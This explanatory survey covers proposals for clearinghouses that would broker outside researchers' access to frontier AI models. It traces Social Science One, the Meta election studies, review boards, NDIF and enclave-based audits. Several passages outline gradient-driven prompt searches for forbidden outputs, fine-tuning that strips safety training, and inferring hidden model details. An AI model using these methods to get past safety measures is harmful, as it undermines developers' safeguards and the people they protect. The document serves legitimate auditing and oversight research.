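# Proposals for national and international clearinghouses for access to frontier AI models

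## What an access clearinghouse is and what it would do

An access clearinghouse for frontier AI models is a proposed institution through which outside researchers could get access to the most capable AI systems to study them. The companies that develop these systems would grant access to the clearinghouse, which would pass it on to researchers after checking who they are, whom they work for and what they plan to do. Some writers call it a broker or an intermediary. "Frontier" has no agreed threshold, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

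Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) come closest to setting out a clearinghouse's duties in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, written with support from the Mozilla Foundation. Their proposed body would select and vet researchers, distribute subsidised credits for using the models, and authorise access to models, data and internal documents through a special interface or a protected test environment. The proposal assumes that developers should not have the final say over which researchers merit privileged access, although they mostly do at present.

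### Closed models and levels of access

A language model consists largely of weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its inner workings and retrain it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders send requests through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send them. The difference between a chat window and an API matters for research because, as *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) explains, an API lets a researcher automate thousands of prompts and sometimes adjust how randomly the model picks its words.

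Researchers who query a model through a developer's interface get back text, perhaps with a few numbers. They can't see the weights, the calculations that produced the answer or the training data, and they may not see the filters around the model. Harrington and Vermeulen mention that image generators from OpenAI and Google at one time added words to users' prompts to make pictures of people more diverse. Anyone studying those pictures was therefore studying the combined effect of the model and the added words. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers also often replace a model without notice, after which nobody can repeat the experiment.

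Researchers use terms from software testing to describe how much of a model an outsider can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines these terms for AI. Black-box access means choosing inputs and reading outputs. That is enough to test, for example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in a language that was rare in its training text. The researcher sends the same requests in both languages and counts the refusals.

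Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. This helps with rare behaviour. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before:

p(answer | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Take a forbidden answer four tokens long, each token with a probability of 0.1. The model will produce it about once in 10,000 tries. A black-box researcher would need around a million samples to measure that rate to within roughly ten per cent, whereas a researcher who can look up the four probabilities multiplies them. (The sum covers one exact wording only, so other ways of giving the same forbidden answer need their own.)

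White-box access is full access to a model. An auditor can inspect its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output), and can also retrain it. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tailor its answers to the user's opinions. With black-box access, an auditor can compare the answers given to self-declared conservatives and liberals. This may reveal pandering, but finding none shows only that those prompts did not elicit it. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier the auditor trains can do this, the model probably does not carry the information needed to pander. This is better evidence than a clean black-box result, though a more sophisticated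 classifier might still succeed.

Researchers define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues group fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, with white-box techniques. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on a researcher's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only when the researcher also changes the training objective. A contract that promised "grey-box access" would therefore leave much unclear about what the researcher may do, so a clearinghouse would have to list each permitted function.

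White-box work doesn't always require a copy of the weights, either. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when researchers can indirectly run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded US facility, applies this idea. According to *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, researchers can probe and change a large model from their own workstations without taking custody of it. Most clearinghouse proposals rely on some version of this, which they call "structured access".

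### One request from start to finish

Suppose a political scientist at a university wants to run the sycophancy test on a closed model.

Before the political scientist can apply, a developer has to grant the clearinghouse access to give out, and decide which models it covers, how deep it goes and what it can be used for. Today each developer decides this for itself, typically in what Brundage and colleagues call bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. A commenter on the forum post *Model access for third-parties* suggested in mid-2026 that a government may now also have a say over unreleased models. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that shares out computing power and credits donated by companies, already works a little like a clearinghouse. Harrington and Vermeulen record that in 2024 Anthropic's contribution to it covered ten researchers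 with projects related to climate change, and excluded evaluations of Claude, Anthropic's own model. Under those terms, a clearinghouse would have had to turn the political scientist away, however good her plan.

Next she applies. Whoever runs the programme, usually the developer, currently decides who is eligible and what an applicant has to reveal. The rules at this stage are fairly clear. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes, six of them run by AI companies, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Nine stated at least one condition of eligibility, and five admitted only certain types of institution.

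Reviewers then decide whether to grant access, the decision a clearinghouse exists to take over from companies. They check that the applicant is who she says she is and is independent of the developer's rivals, and they judge whether her plan needs the access she asks for. Bucknall and Trager's standard is "minimal sufficient access", the least that will let the work go ahead. This applicant needs activations, but not a version of the model without its safety training. In company programmes, the company's own staff make these judgements, which leaves them free to prefer research that suits the company.

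The proposals disagree about how much of the developer's power to decide on access should move to others. Under one early plan, a review board would read the applicant's goals, requested type of access and ethics statement, then make a recommendation that the developer could still approve, reject or defer. Harrington and Vermeulen would have the independent body authorise access itself. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) would let trusted universities and nonprofits approve their own researchers, with each organisation answering for any misuse under its API keys (the codes that identify an account to the developer).

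If a request for access is approved, someone has to decide what form the access takes and how long it lasts. The researcher might log in to a research API, send code for the developer to run, or work at a terminal in the developer's offices. Developers currently make these decisions, and they often don't specify a length. Lavinda found no stated duration in six of the ten programmes. When developers do set a period, it can be short. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

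The proposals tend to overlook that researchers may also need approval from their own university. Lavinda's research team won a 25-seat workspace from an AI provider, but university policy required the IT department to review even free AI tools. Lavinda reports requesting that review, receiving an automatic ticket, and having no substantive reply 18 days later. This one case doesn't show how common such delays are, but a clearinghouse that dealt only with developers would not address them.

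The system logs what the political scientist does while she works. Developers currently read these logs and decide what counts as misuse, and they can suspend an account that looks suspicious to them. A clearinghouse could keep its own audit trail of who connected and what operations they ran, and investigate an alarm before anyone cuts off her access. It is harder to decide whether the developer should see the same trail, since it would reveal what a critic was looking for long before she published.

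Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of studies that draw on non-public information, according to Brundage and colleagues. A clearinghouse could set one rule for everybody on who may delay or redact results. Under the rule that Longpre and colleagues borrow from computer security, the researcher reports a flaw promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

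The final step is ending access, which is technically easy. Charnock and colleagues point to other industries in which auditors get temporary accounts that expire automatically. The developer currently decides when access ends and whether the same version of the model stays available to a second team that wants to check the findings. Harrington and Vermeulen want some researchers to have continuing access, because monitoring a model over time does not fit into a project with an end date. They leave the rules on length, confidentiality and publication to a future consultation. Between five and seven of Lavinda's ten programmes, depending on how one reads the terms, do not state who is liable if something goes wrong.

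### Auditors, safe harbours and published weights

An auditor tests the model itself and states a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. A clearinghouse would reach no conclusion of its own, so it could admit two teams that then published opposite findings about the same model and still have done its job. One organisation might still do both kinds of work. Harrington and Vermeulen list the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that evaluates models, as a possible host for a clearinghouse.

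Under the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues drafted, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical version, it promises not to penalise their accounts. These promises protect people who already have access, but they would not let our political scientist see a model's activations. A company that promises to leave researchers' accounts alone also needs a way to tell researchers from attackers, and Longpre and colleagues would prefer to have an independent third party review researchers in advance, much as a clearinghouse would. A clearinghouse's users would also want the legal promise, since approval of a research plan does not by itself stop a lawsuit.

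When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and study it at any depth, without an account that the developer could close. But Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, stress that a downloadable model can spread worldwide, that no one can retract it, and that its developer can no longer see who uses it or how. For some purposes, researchers can work on open models instead of closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an open model, which researchers then tried on the closed ones. Some behaviour, however, appears only in the most capable systems, and researchers told Bucknall and Trager that they had dropped projects because they lacked access to suitable models.

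### Scrutiny against theft and misuse

A clearinghouse has to serve two competing aims: allowing independent scrutiny of models and keeping them from thieves and people who would use them to do harm. Outside scrutiny is needed because developers have reasons not to look hard for faults in their own products, and even a willing company lacks the staff to study everything. GovAI's *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, an early proposal from a British research organisation, addresses both aims by recommending that NAIRR provide infrastructure for research on large models through an API, and that this infrastructure guard against misuse.

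The functions that researchers want are often the ones that can expose a model's details or weaken its safeguards. Token probabilities let researchers measure rare behaviour, but researchers have also used such outputs to work out hidden details of a closed model's architecture. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that a model does not normally show, and it can also remove the model's safety training. Some risk remains even if the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues observe that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, but that certain combinations of weights and activations might allow an outsider to reconstruct the model.

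Technology can ease the conflict in some cases. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the nonprofit OpenMined placed an Anthropic model and a set of biology questions from the UK AI Safety Institute inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that neither side could look into. The institute never had the weights, and Anthropic saw the code that fed in the questions but not the questions themselves. After setup, the evaluation ran in under two hours. That is encouraging for a fixed set of questions, but it is harder to accommodate a researcher who wants to explore the model's activations and change her approach partway through. Charnock and colleagues expect that such privacy tools will need to become more efficient and less laborious before anyone can rely on them at scale.

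Somebody would therefore still have to judge particular requests. Casper and colleagues see a need for a process in which a developer can object to an auditor's specific request and a third party rules on the objection. They do not say who the third party should be, but a clearinghouse would be an obvious candidate, provided it employed people who could tell genuine security objections from pretexts.

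## Brokers for social media data and the first proposal for a model review board, 2018–2022

Academics had already set up a body to make similar judgements about social media data. In 2018 Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One to pass data from Facebook to outside researchers. They worked out the plan days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which began when an academic sold Facebook users' data to a commercial firm. The scandal gave Facebook reason both to want independent research on its effects and to be nervous about giving data to professors.

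### Social Science One

In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, King and Persily (2019) argue that no company will give the same person full access to its data and full freedom to publish. A company's employees and consultants can see everything but need its permission to publish, while outside academics can publish what they like but see very little. The paper's design therefore gives access and freedom to publish to different people. A commission of senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn whatever it needed about Facebook's data and systems, and give up the right to publish from them freely. Once it knew what data existed, it would invite proposals from other academics, who would get the data for their own projects and publish without Facebook's approval.

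The commission made the final decision on who received data, after peer review and a separate ethics review. Facebook had no role in choosing reviewers or projects. Eight foundations, with deliberately wide political differences, pooled their money to pay for the research so that no study had a single funder. The Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, handled the grants and helped with peer review. Facebook kept the underlying data, and researchers would mostly analyse extracts on secure servers without taking a copy.

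Facebook still kept considerable control. Together with the foundations, it appointed the two co-chairs, King and Persily. It also agreed the general topic, which it described as covering only upcoming elections. This excluded the 2016 US vote, which had caused much of the alarm. Facebook could step in if a project threatened privacy, trade secrets, litigation or its legal obligations. King and Persily defended these rights, arguing that no company would take part without such rights. In return, if Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had to announce it publicly and could do so without anyone's permission.

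### Twenty months of delay

In July 2018 Facebook committed to sharing data about the web links that people posted. Researchers expected to get every link that at least 20 accounts had shared, with at least one public share. That meant about 2 million different links a week, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019). Social Science One announced the first winning teams in April 2019. Four months later many of them were still waiting for the data, according to BuzzFeed News's *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They're Still Waiting*.

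In a letter of 27 August, quoted in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), the funders wrote that 83 scholars had only part of the promised data and that some could not complete their approved research. The funders recommended winding the project down if the full set did not arrive by 30 September.

Facebook did not deliver the full dataset. It had supplied a reduced version with about 32 million links, which Social Science One described as covering only how often people had shared each link publicly. On 11 December, Social Science One's European advisers and both co-chairs publicly called the situation "untenable". The foundations ended their support the same month. One of the donors, John Arnold, said little could be learned from the data Facebook had made available.

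Facebook released the full dataset on 13 February 2020, to 60 researchers at 30 universities according to Nayak's *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media’s impact* (2020). It held more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million links, including which types of user had viewed, clicked and shared them. The co-chairs had expected the work to take about two months, but it took twenty. King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, attributed most of the delay to negotiations over privacy law. Facebook sometimes argued that the EU's data protection regulation and its own settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing data about individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but conceded that Facebook had paid a $5 billion fine after Cambridge Analytica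 and would bear the consequences if their reading was wrong.

The solution was differential privacy, a set of techniques that remove some values from a dataset and add random noise to others, so that nobody can work out what a particular person did. These changes also make analyses less precise. King and Persily compared using the altered data to having a large sample instead of the whole population, and warned that some valid questions about small groups might become impossible to answer.

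People close to the project disagreed about Facebook's motives. An anonymous source told BuzzFeed News that the company feared what researchers might uncover, while Joshua Tucker of New York University, one of the academics waiting for data, did not believe it was stalling on purpose. The motive may not matter much for the design of a broker, since the commission had approved researchers but had no data to give them either way. According to King and Persily, Facebook kept its promise not to take part in selecting researchers or approving findings. But they could not make it deliver, and they eventually asked regulators to create legal protection for research and even to require companies to share data. European planners soon built this lesson into their own proposal for an intermediary.

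### The missing half of the users

On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced that its US data had omitted the roughly half of its American users who had no detectable political leaning. Researchers had already been using the data for about two years, according to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021).

The error affected at least one study. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, by Jennifer Allen and three co-authors, compared the Facebook dataset with a representative sample of web users. Fake news made up 10 per cent of clicks on Facebook in the dataset, but 2.5 per cent in the sample. In an addendum, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis on corrected data, and the dataset's figure fell to 7 per cent. The omission had made Facebook look worse than it was, which counts against any suspicion that the company had doctored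 the numbers in its own favour.

The remaining gap, between 2.5 and 7 per cent, arose because Facebook had included only links with at least 100 public shares. Among links that people view, fake news is more likely to be shared publicly, so the threshold removed a larger share of ordinary links than of false ones. A lower threshold, like the one researchers had first expected, would probably have distorted the data less.

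The European advisers had recognized this weakness in December 2019, when they asked for independent auditors to verify the data that platforms supplied. Carefully vetting researchers does not make a study reliable if nobody outside the company can check the data they receive.

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook's next large collaboration had no standing broker. For a study of the 2020 US election, King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Tucker to the company, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Stroud and Tucker picked 15 more academics. The team ran experiments in which some users left Facebook or Instagram for a time, or saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of the algorithm's order, and surveyed them about politics. The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature*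 in July 2023.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the collaboration's independent observer and attended more than 500 hours of its meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think the project should be a model for others. He said the researchers had "independence by permission". Wagner described the details to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of results. They took no money from Meta, Facebook's parent company, but Meta paid for the research. They never held the raw data on individual users, and instead checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test.

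Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner's account supports this claim on pay and interpretation, but it is hard to see how researchers who could not run their own analyses had operational independence.

Some of Meta's influence was subtler than a veto. Its researchers suggested finishing the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The resulting papers led to headlines that suited the company. But Wagner would not call this manipulation, because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics had agreed to the order.

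In another episode, a team asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, because another paper was already using a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. King and Persily's commission was meant to solve this problem by having some academics inside the company who knew what to ask for.

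Longpre and colleagues, who propose that universities vet AI researchers, cite the University of Michigan as the "trusted intermediary" in a similar arrangement. However, Michigan did not broker the original studies, and its role began on 27 July 2023, when its Social Media Archive (SOMAR) opened the finished data to other researchers. ICPSR, the Michigan research centre that houses SOMAR, announced the release in *Data from U.S. 2020 Presidential Election Facebook and Instagram Study Now Available* (2023). SOMAR's process resembles a clearinghouse. Applicants submit a research plan, ethics papers and evidence that they have handled sensitive data responsibly. The lead researcher must have a doctorate or equivalent, and their institution must sign an agreement with Michigan. Approved researchers work inside a secure virtual environment. If an institution wants to change the agreement, legal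 review usually takes up to six weeks and sometimes three months.

Michigan was not entirely at arm's length from Meta, which had given $1.3 million to build the archive, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M pairs with Meta to build social media data archive*. Its position was not secure either. Michigan also reviewed applications for the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts, until Meta (2025) gave that job to CASD, a French data centre, and moved the application portal to a site of its own. CASD is also independent, although Meta selected it.

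### The foundation model review board

The first plan for a comparable body for AI appeared in May 2022, when developers differed in how they gave access to their models. Meta had just released a large language model to researchers, OpenAI offered an API, and Google had published only papers about its largest models. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues (2022), all then at Stanford, thought it was a mistake for each company to decide on access alone. They proposed a review board for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products.

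A developer would first announce which models it was offering and which research questions it considered most pressing. A researcher would reply with a two- or three-page proposal covering the aims of the work, why it mattered, the type of access and amount of computing it needed, and the possible harms and how to limit them. Early results from a smaller model would help the application. Applicants would also have to link to any similar proposal they had sent to another developer.

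At least three board members, including one from the developer concerned, would review each proposal. They would weigh its scientific merit, its importance and the strength of its ethics statement, and could question the applicant or negotiate a different type of access. The chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the request. The developer would make the decision, and the wider research community would be able to see if it went against the recommendation.

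Liang and colleagues do not argue at length for leaving the decision with the developer, but their reasons are easy to infer. The board was voluntary, so companies had to want to join. The researchers feared that a board without developers might achieve little and lose touch with reality, while one dominated by developers would not win public trust. They also hoped that discussion would bring out facts that changed a company's mind, and that shared norms would grow out of many individual decisions. On this view, the board was meant to improve the developer's judgement and did not need the power to overrule the developer.

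### What an advisory board could have changed

Social Science One had more power than the proposed board would have had, because its choice of researchers was final, but that power was worth little while Facebook controlled the data. The board would have had the same problem with developers. A developer could have left its newest model out of the call for proposals, and the public would have seen no rejection because nobody would have applied to study it. The plan also had no remedy if a developer approved a project and then delivered late or delivered something other than what it had promised. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might give researchers a slightly different model from the one the public uses. Researchers might find this as hard to detect as the absence of half of Facebook's users from its data.

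The remaining option is publicity, but the record of Social Science One is only weak evidence that it moves companies. Facebook released the full data nine weeks after the co-chairs complained publicly, but the engineering must have been well advanced by then, and the funders' earlier ultimatum had passed without result.

But publicity might work better with several developers than with one. Applicants had to link their parallel proposals, so anyone could have noticed that one company had accepted a study of bias and another had rejected it. Facebook never faced a comparison like that. A company that disliked the comparison could have left the board, but people would have noticed its departure.

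Models are also easier to share than user data in some respects. Privacy law, the greatest obstacle for Social Science One, matters less when researchers want to query a model than when they want records of people's behaviour. A developer that already sells API access has no dataset to build and can open a researcher's account in minutes. An advisory board might therefore have worked quite well for subsidised credits and simple black-box studies. Access to a model's internals is more like the Facebook case, because the company has to build something new and take on the risk, and a recommendation gives it little reason to act quickly.

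No developer appears to have adopted the board. Soon after the proposal, Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* said Liang's centre focused on benchmarking, which means testing models on standard tasks. Harrington and Vermeulen, who surveyed six developers in 2024, still described the board as a proposal.

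## What a research interface must offer, from the 2023 studies to today's access levels

The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 would have asked applicants what type of access they needed, but developers offered few types at the time. Outsiders could download an open model or query a closed one, but to look inside a closed model they more or less had to work for its developer. Researchers have since tried to work out what an interface between these extremes would need to do.

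### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the idea of a middle way its name. The paper starts from the observation that a model is both information and a tool. People can copy and inspect a file of weights, and they can also use it to write essays or sort social media posts. Publishing the file gives away both, but a developer that keeps it on its own servers can let people use the model while setting rules, watching for violations and withdrawing functions that turn out to be dangerous. Structured access is this kind of controlled interaction, which also stops users from getting round the rules by altering or copying the model.

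Publishing only part of the information works less well. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the complete system.

Shevlane suggested two ways to let outsiders study a closed model's internals. A researcher could upload a program that automates the analysis, and the developer would run it and return the results. Or the developer could open a deeper interface to trusted researchers who promised not to share anything that would help others copy the model. Shevlane left open how much detail this interface could safely expose, for instance single neurons or only whole layers.

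The chapter also sketches a "GitHub for structured access", a shared platform where many developers would place their models and an expert body would decide who could use which capabilities. This is close to a clearinghouse, but Shevlane meant it mainly for academic labs and companies that could not afford to build their own interface, which the largest developers already had.

### What researchers lacked in 2023

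Bucknall and Trager studied which functions researchers needed. They sorted access into five groups: sampling answers from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background material such as training data or related models. Inspecting and modifying are separate permissions, because a researcher can set part of a model to zero and watch what goes wrong without seeing the original values.

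They then examined 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. Company researchers had inside access to the model in 26 of their 37 papers, and academics in one of 18. Most of the other academic papers used open models. None of the 19 papers on alignment (making models behave as people intend) or the 25 on interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) relied on an API alone. The search began with the publications of five AI companies and research labs, so it probably overstates the share of insiders. It also omits studies that researchers were unable to carry out.

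Interviews with 12 researchers helped fill that gap. Seven, all academics, described access as a major factor in choosing projects. From the papers and interviews, Bucknall and Trager drew up a list of functions for a research API, each of which makes possible some experiment that would otherwise fail.

**Model information.** A research API would tell users which model they were querying, roughly how large it was and how the developer had trained it. In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published an explanation of "mode collapse", a model's tendency to give much the same answer every time. Janus assumed that the model had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. Several sources later told janus that it had not, which invalidated the explanation but not the observations.

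**Output probabilities and sampling control.** A language model gives every possible next token a score, z. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, using a setting called temperature, T, to control how random the choice is:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, a harmless one with a score of 2 and a harmful one with a score of 0. The model picks the harmful token about 12 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2 per cent of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the harmful token's probability. A safety test at a fixed low temperature would therefore miss a harmful token that users at a temperature of 1 see about one time in eight. Researchers also need the probabilities to calculate perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a given text.

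A research interface must offer stable versions of models. To find out whether a new model flatters users more than the old one did, a researcher has to ask both the same questions. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the comparison is impossible unless somebody ran the same test on it earlier.

**Fine-tuning.** A researcher can retrain a model on a few examples to test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. One interviewee wanted to study how fine-tuning changes models but could not do the project without a practical way to fine-tune them. Using the largest open models instead was too expensive and complicated. Researchers also want to know which fine-tuning procedure an API uses, since two companies' models might respond differently only because the procedures differ.

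**Model families** are sets of models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning. Jerry Wei and colleagues needed such a set in 2023 to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions. They left OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT out of one comparison because they could not tell whether the two models differed only in this training, or even whether both came from the same base model.

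Bucknall and Trager did not ask for access to weights or activations because they considered both too sensitive and the methods for studying them too immature. One interviewee was fairly sure that no interpretability research had advanced far enough to support confident claims about safety.

### The argument over black-box audits

Three months later, Casper, Bucknall and 19 colleagues argued that audits needed this kind of access. They said an auditor with only black-box access has to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try them all.

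If a model answers n randomly chosen prompts without a failure, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 prompts, that is one failure in 1,000. This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for prompts that make the model fail.

Gradients make the search far more efficient. They show which small changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, so a program can make a promising change, recalculate and repeat. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them. An auditor with access to activations can also change the model's internal state directly and look for failures that are hard to trigger through text.

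Casper and colleagues also objected that in a black-box audit, a developer that knows the test questions can correct its model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access as well, meaning access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor who knows, for example, that an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's answers in training can more easily decide which biases to test for.

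*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice, and the same test works on models with quite different designs. The paper also considers when stronger access is needed. A study of how a chatbot treats different users may need only the chatbot's answers. Black-box access is much weaker for showing that a model will not do something.

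The case for white-box access is also stronger for some methods than for others. By 2024, attacks that use gradients and fine-tuning had exposed faults in models, but Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for interpreting a model's internals were imperfect. A clearinghouse would have reason to offer access for both, but it should not treat a reassuring result from an interpretability tool as proof of safety.

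### Running experiments on a model's internals

Most interpretability research requires the researcher's code to read or change values inside the model while it is processing a prompt. Commercial APIs do not allow this. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre in Illinois, allows it for open models.

In the system described in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer using NNsight, a free software library. NNsight delays running the experiment and first converts the code into a graph that lists which values to read, what to compute from them and where to put the results back into the model. The researcher's computer sends this graph to NDIF, whose servers already have the model loaded. The servers insert the graph's steps, run the model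 and return only the values the researcher asked to save.

In one example, the researcher prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to a high value. The model then produces "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The change takes three lines of code. Many people can share one copy of a model, because each experiment leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon that also lets staff examine models on a remote cluster, but it runs arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy. Garçon suggests that developers of closed models can build such tools when their own employees need them.

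NDIF is now open. Access is free for researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Researchers clearly needed it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 61 per cent of those published since February 2023 still used models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Much better open models existed, but many researchers probably lacked the hardware and engineering skills to run them.

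NDIF does not host closed models, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to support its approach. A developer would have to agree, and someone would have to host the weights. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes a possible network of hosts, some of them neutral third parties. Contracts would forbid users to extract weights, and hosts would limit how much data could leave the system. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If all users together could download two gigabytes a day, copying the model would take 1,000 days, which would give an alert host plenty of time to notice.

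A limit on volume does not protect secrets that take up little space. NNsight currently requires users to download a version of the model from Hugging Face, a public repository, before they can send a request, and a closed developer may regard even the model's structure as a trade secret. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees warned that any interface to a model's internals would reveal the number and size of its components. Another interviewee thought that some experiments could work without showing researchers the exact values. A closed version of NDIF would probably have to offer fewer operations, at least to researchers who had not signed a confidentiality agreement.

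### Writing code for a system the researcher cannot see

OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the secure enclave trial, described a different method in its 2023 *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*. It said that outsiders could not check many important AI products, and that the few who could often received more access than they needed. Under its scheme, the researcher writes and tests code on a mock version of the system, which has the same structure but contains nothing secret, then submits the code to run on the real one.

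*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* describes how the video platform Dailymotion used this method to let outsiders study its recommendation algorithm. The company put its real data, which linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it, on a secure server. Researchers received mock data to develop their code and proposed a topic to the company. The arrangement avoided extensive legal review, while Facebook had twenty months of delay. Dailymotion's task was easier, however, because its dataset described videos and Facebook's described what people had done.

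Evaluators can use the same approach to query a language model's training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a test in which an evaluator used mock records to write a query for private data they could not read directly. OpenMined's software, PySyft, runs on a server in the AI company's own cloud. The UK government's case study, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, contrasts this with APIs that companies design themselves, where a company can decide which audits to support and reject the rest as too expensive.

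To work for closed models, the scheme would need a good mock model. A small open model might be enough to check that the code runs, but it may lack the behaviour the researcher wants to study. The researcher would then have to revise the code after seeing the first real results, and each revision would need another approval. A clearinghouse could employ reviewers to handle these requests quickly and without showing them to the developer.

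Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, stress that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. Test questions lose much of their value once a developer has seen them, because the developer can train the model on them. OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute was meant to show how an enclave could protect both sides, but neither side had real secrets at stake. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the biology questions were also public.

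AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute went further in an August 2026 pilot that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, with cryptographic checks to show that both sides' material stayed private.

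This is good evidence that the method can work on a closed commercial model. But Flash-Lite was a light model from an older generation, and the evaluators only sent it prompts and collected the responses, without examining its internals. Enclaves also remain awkward to use because, as Charnock and colleagues note, all parties still have to be online at the same time.

### Three levels of access

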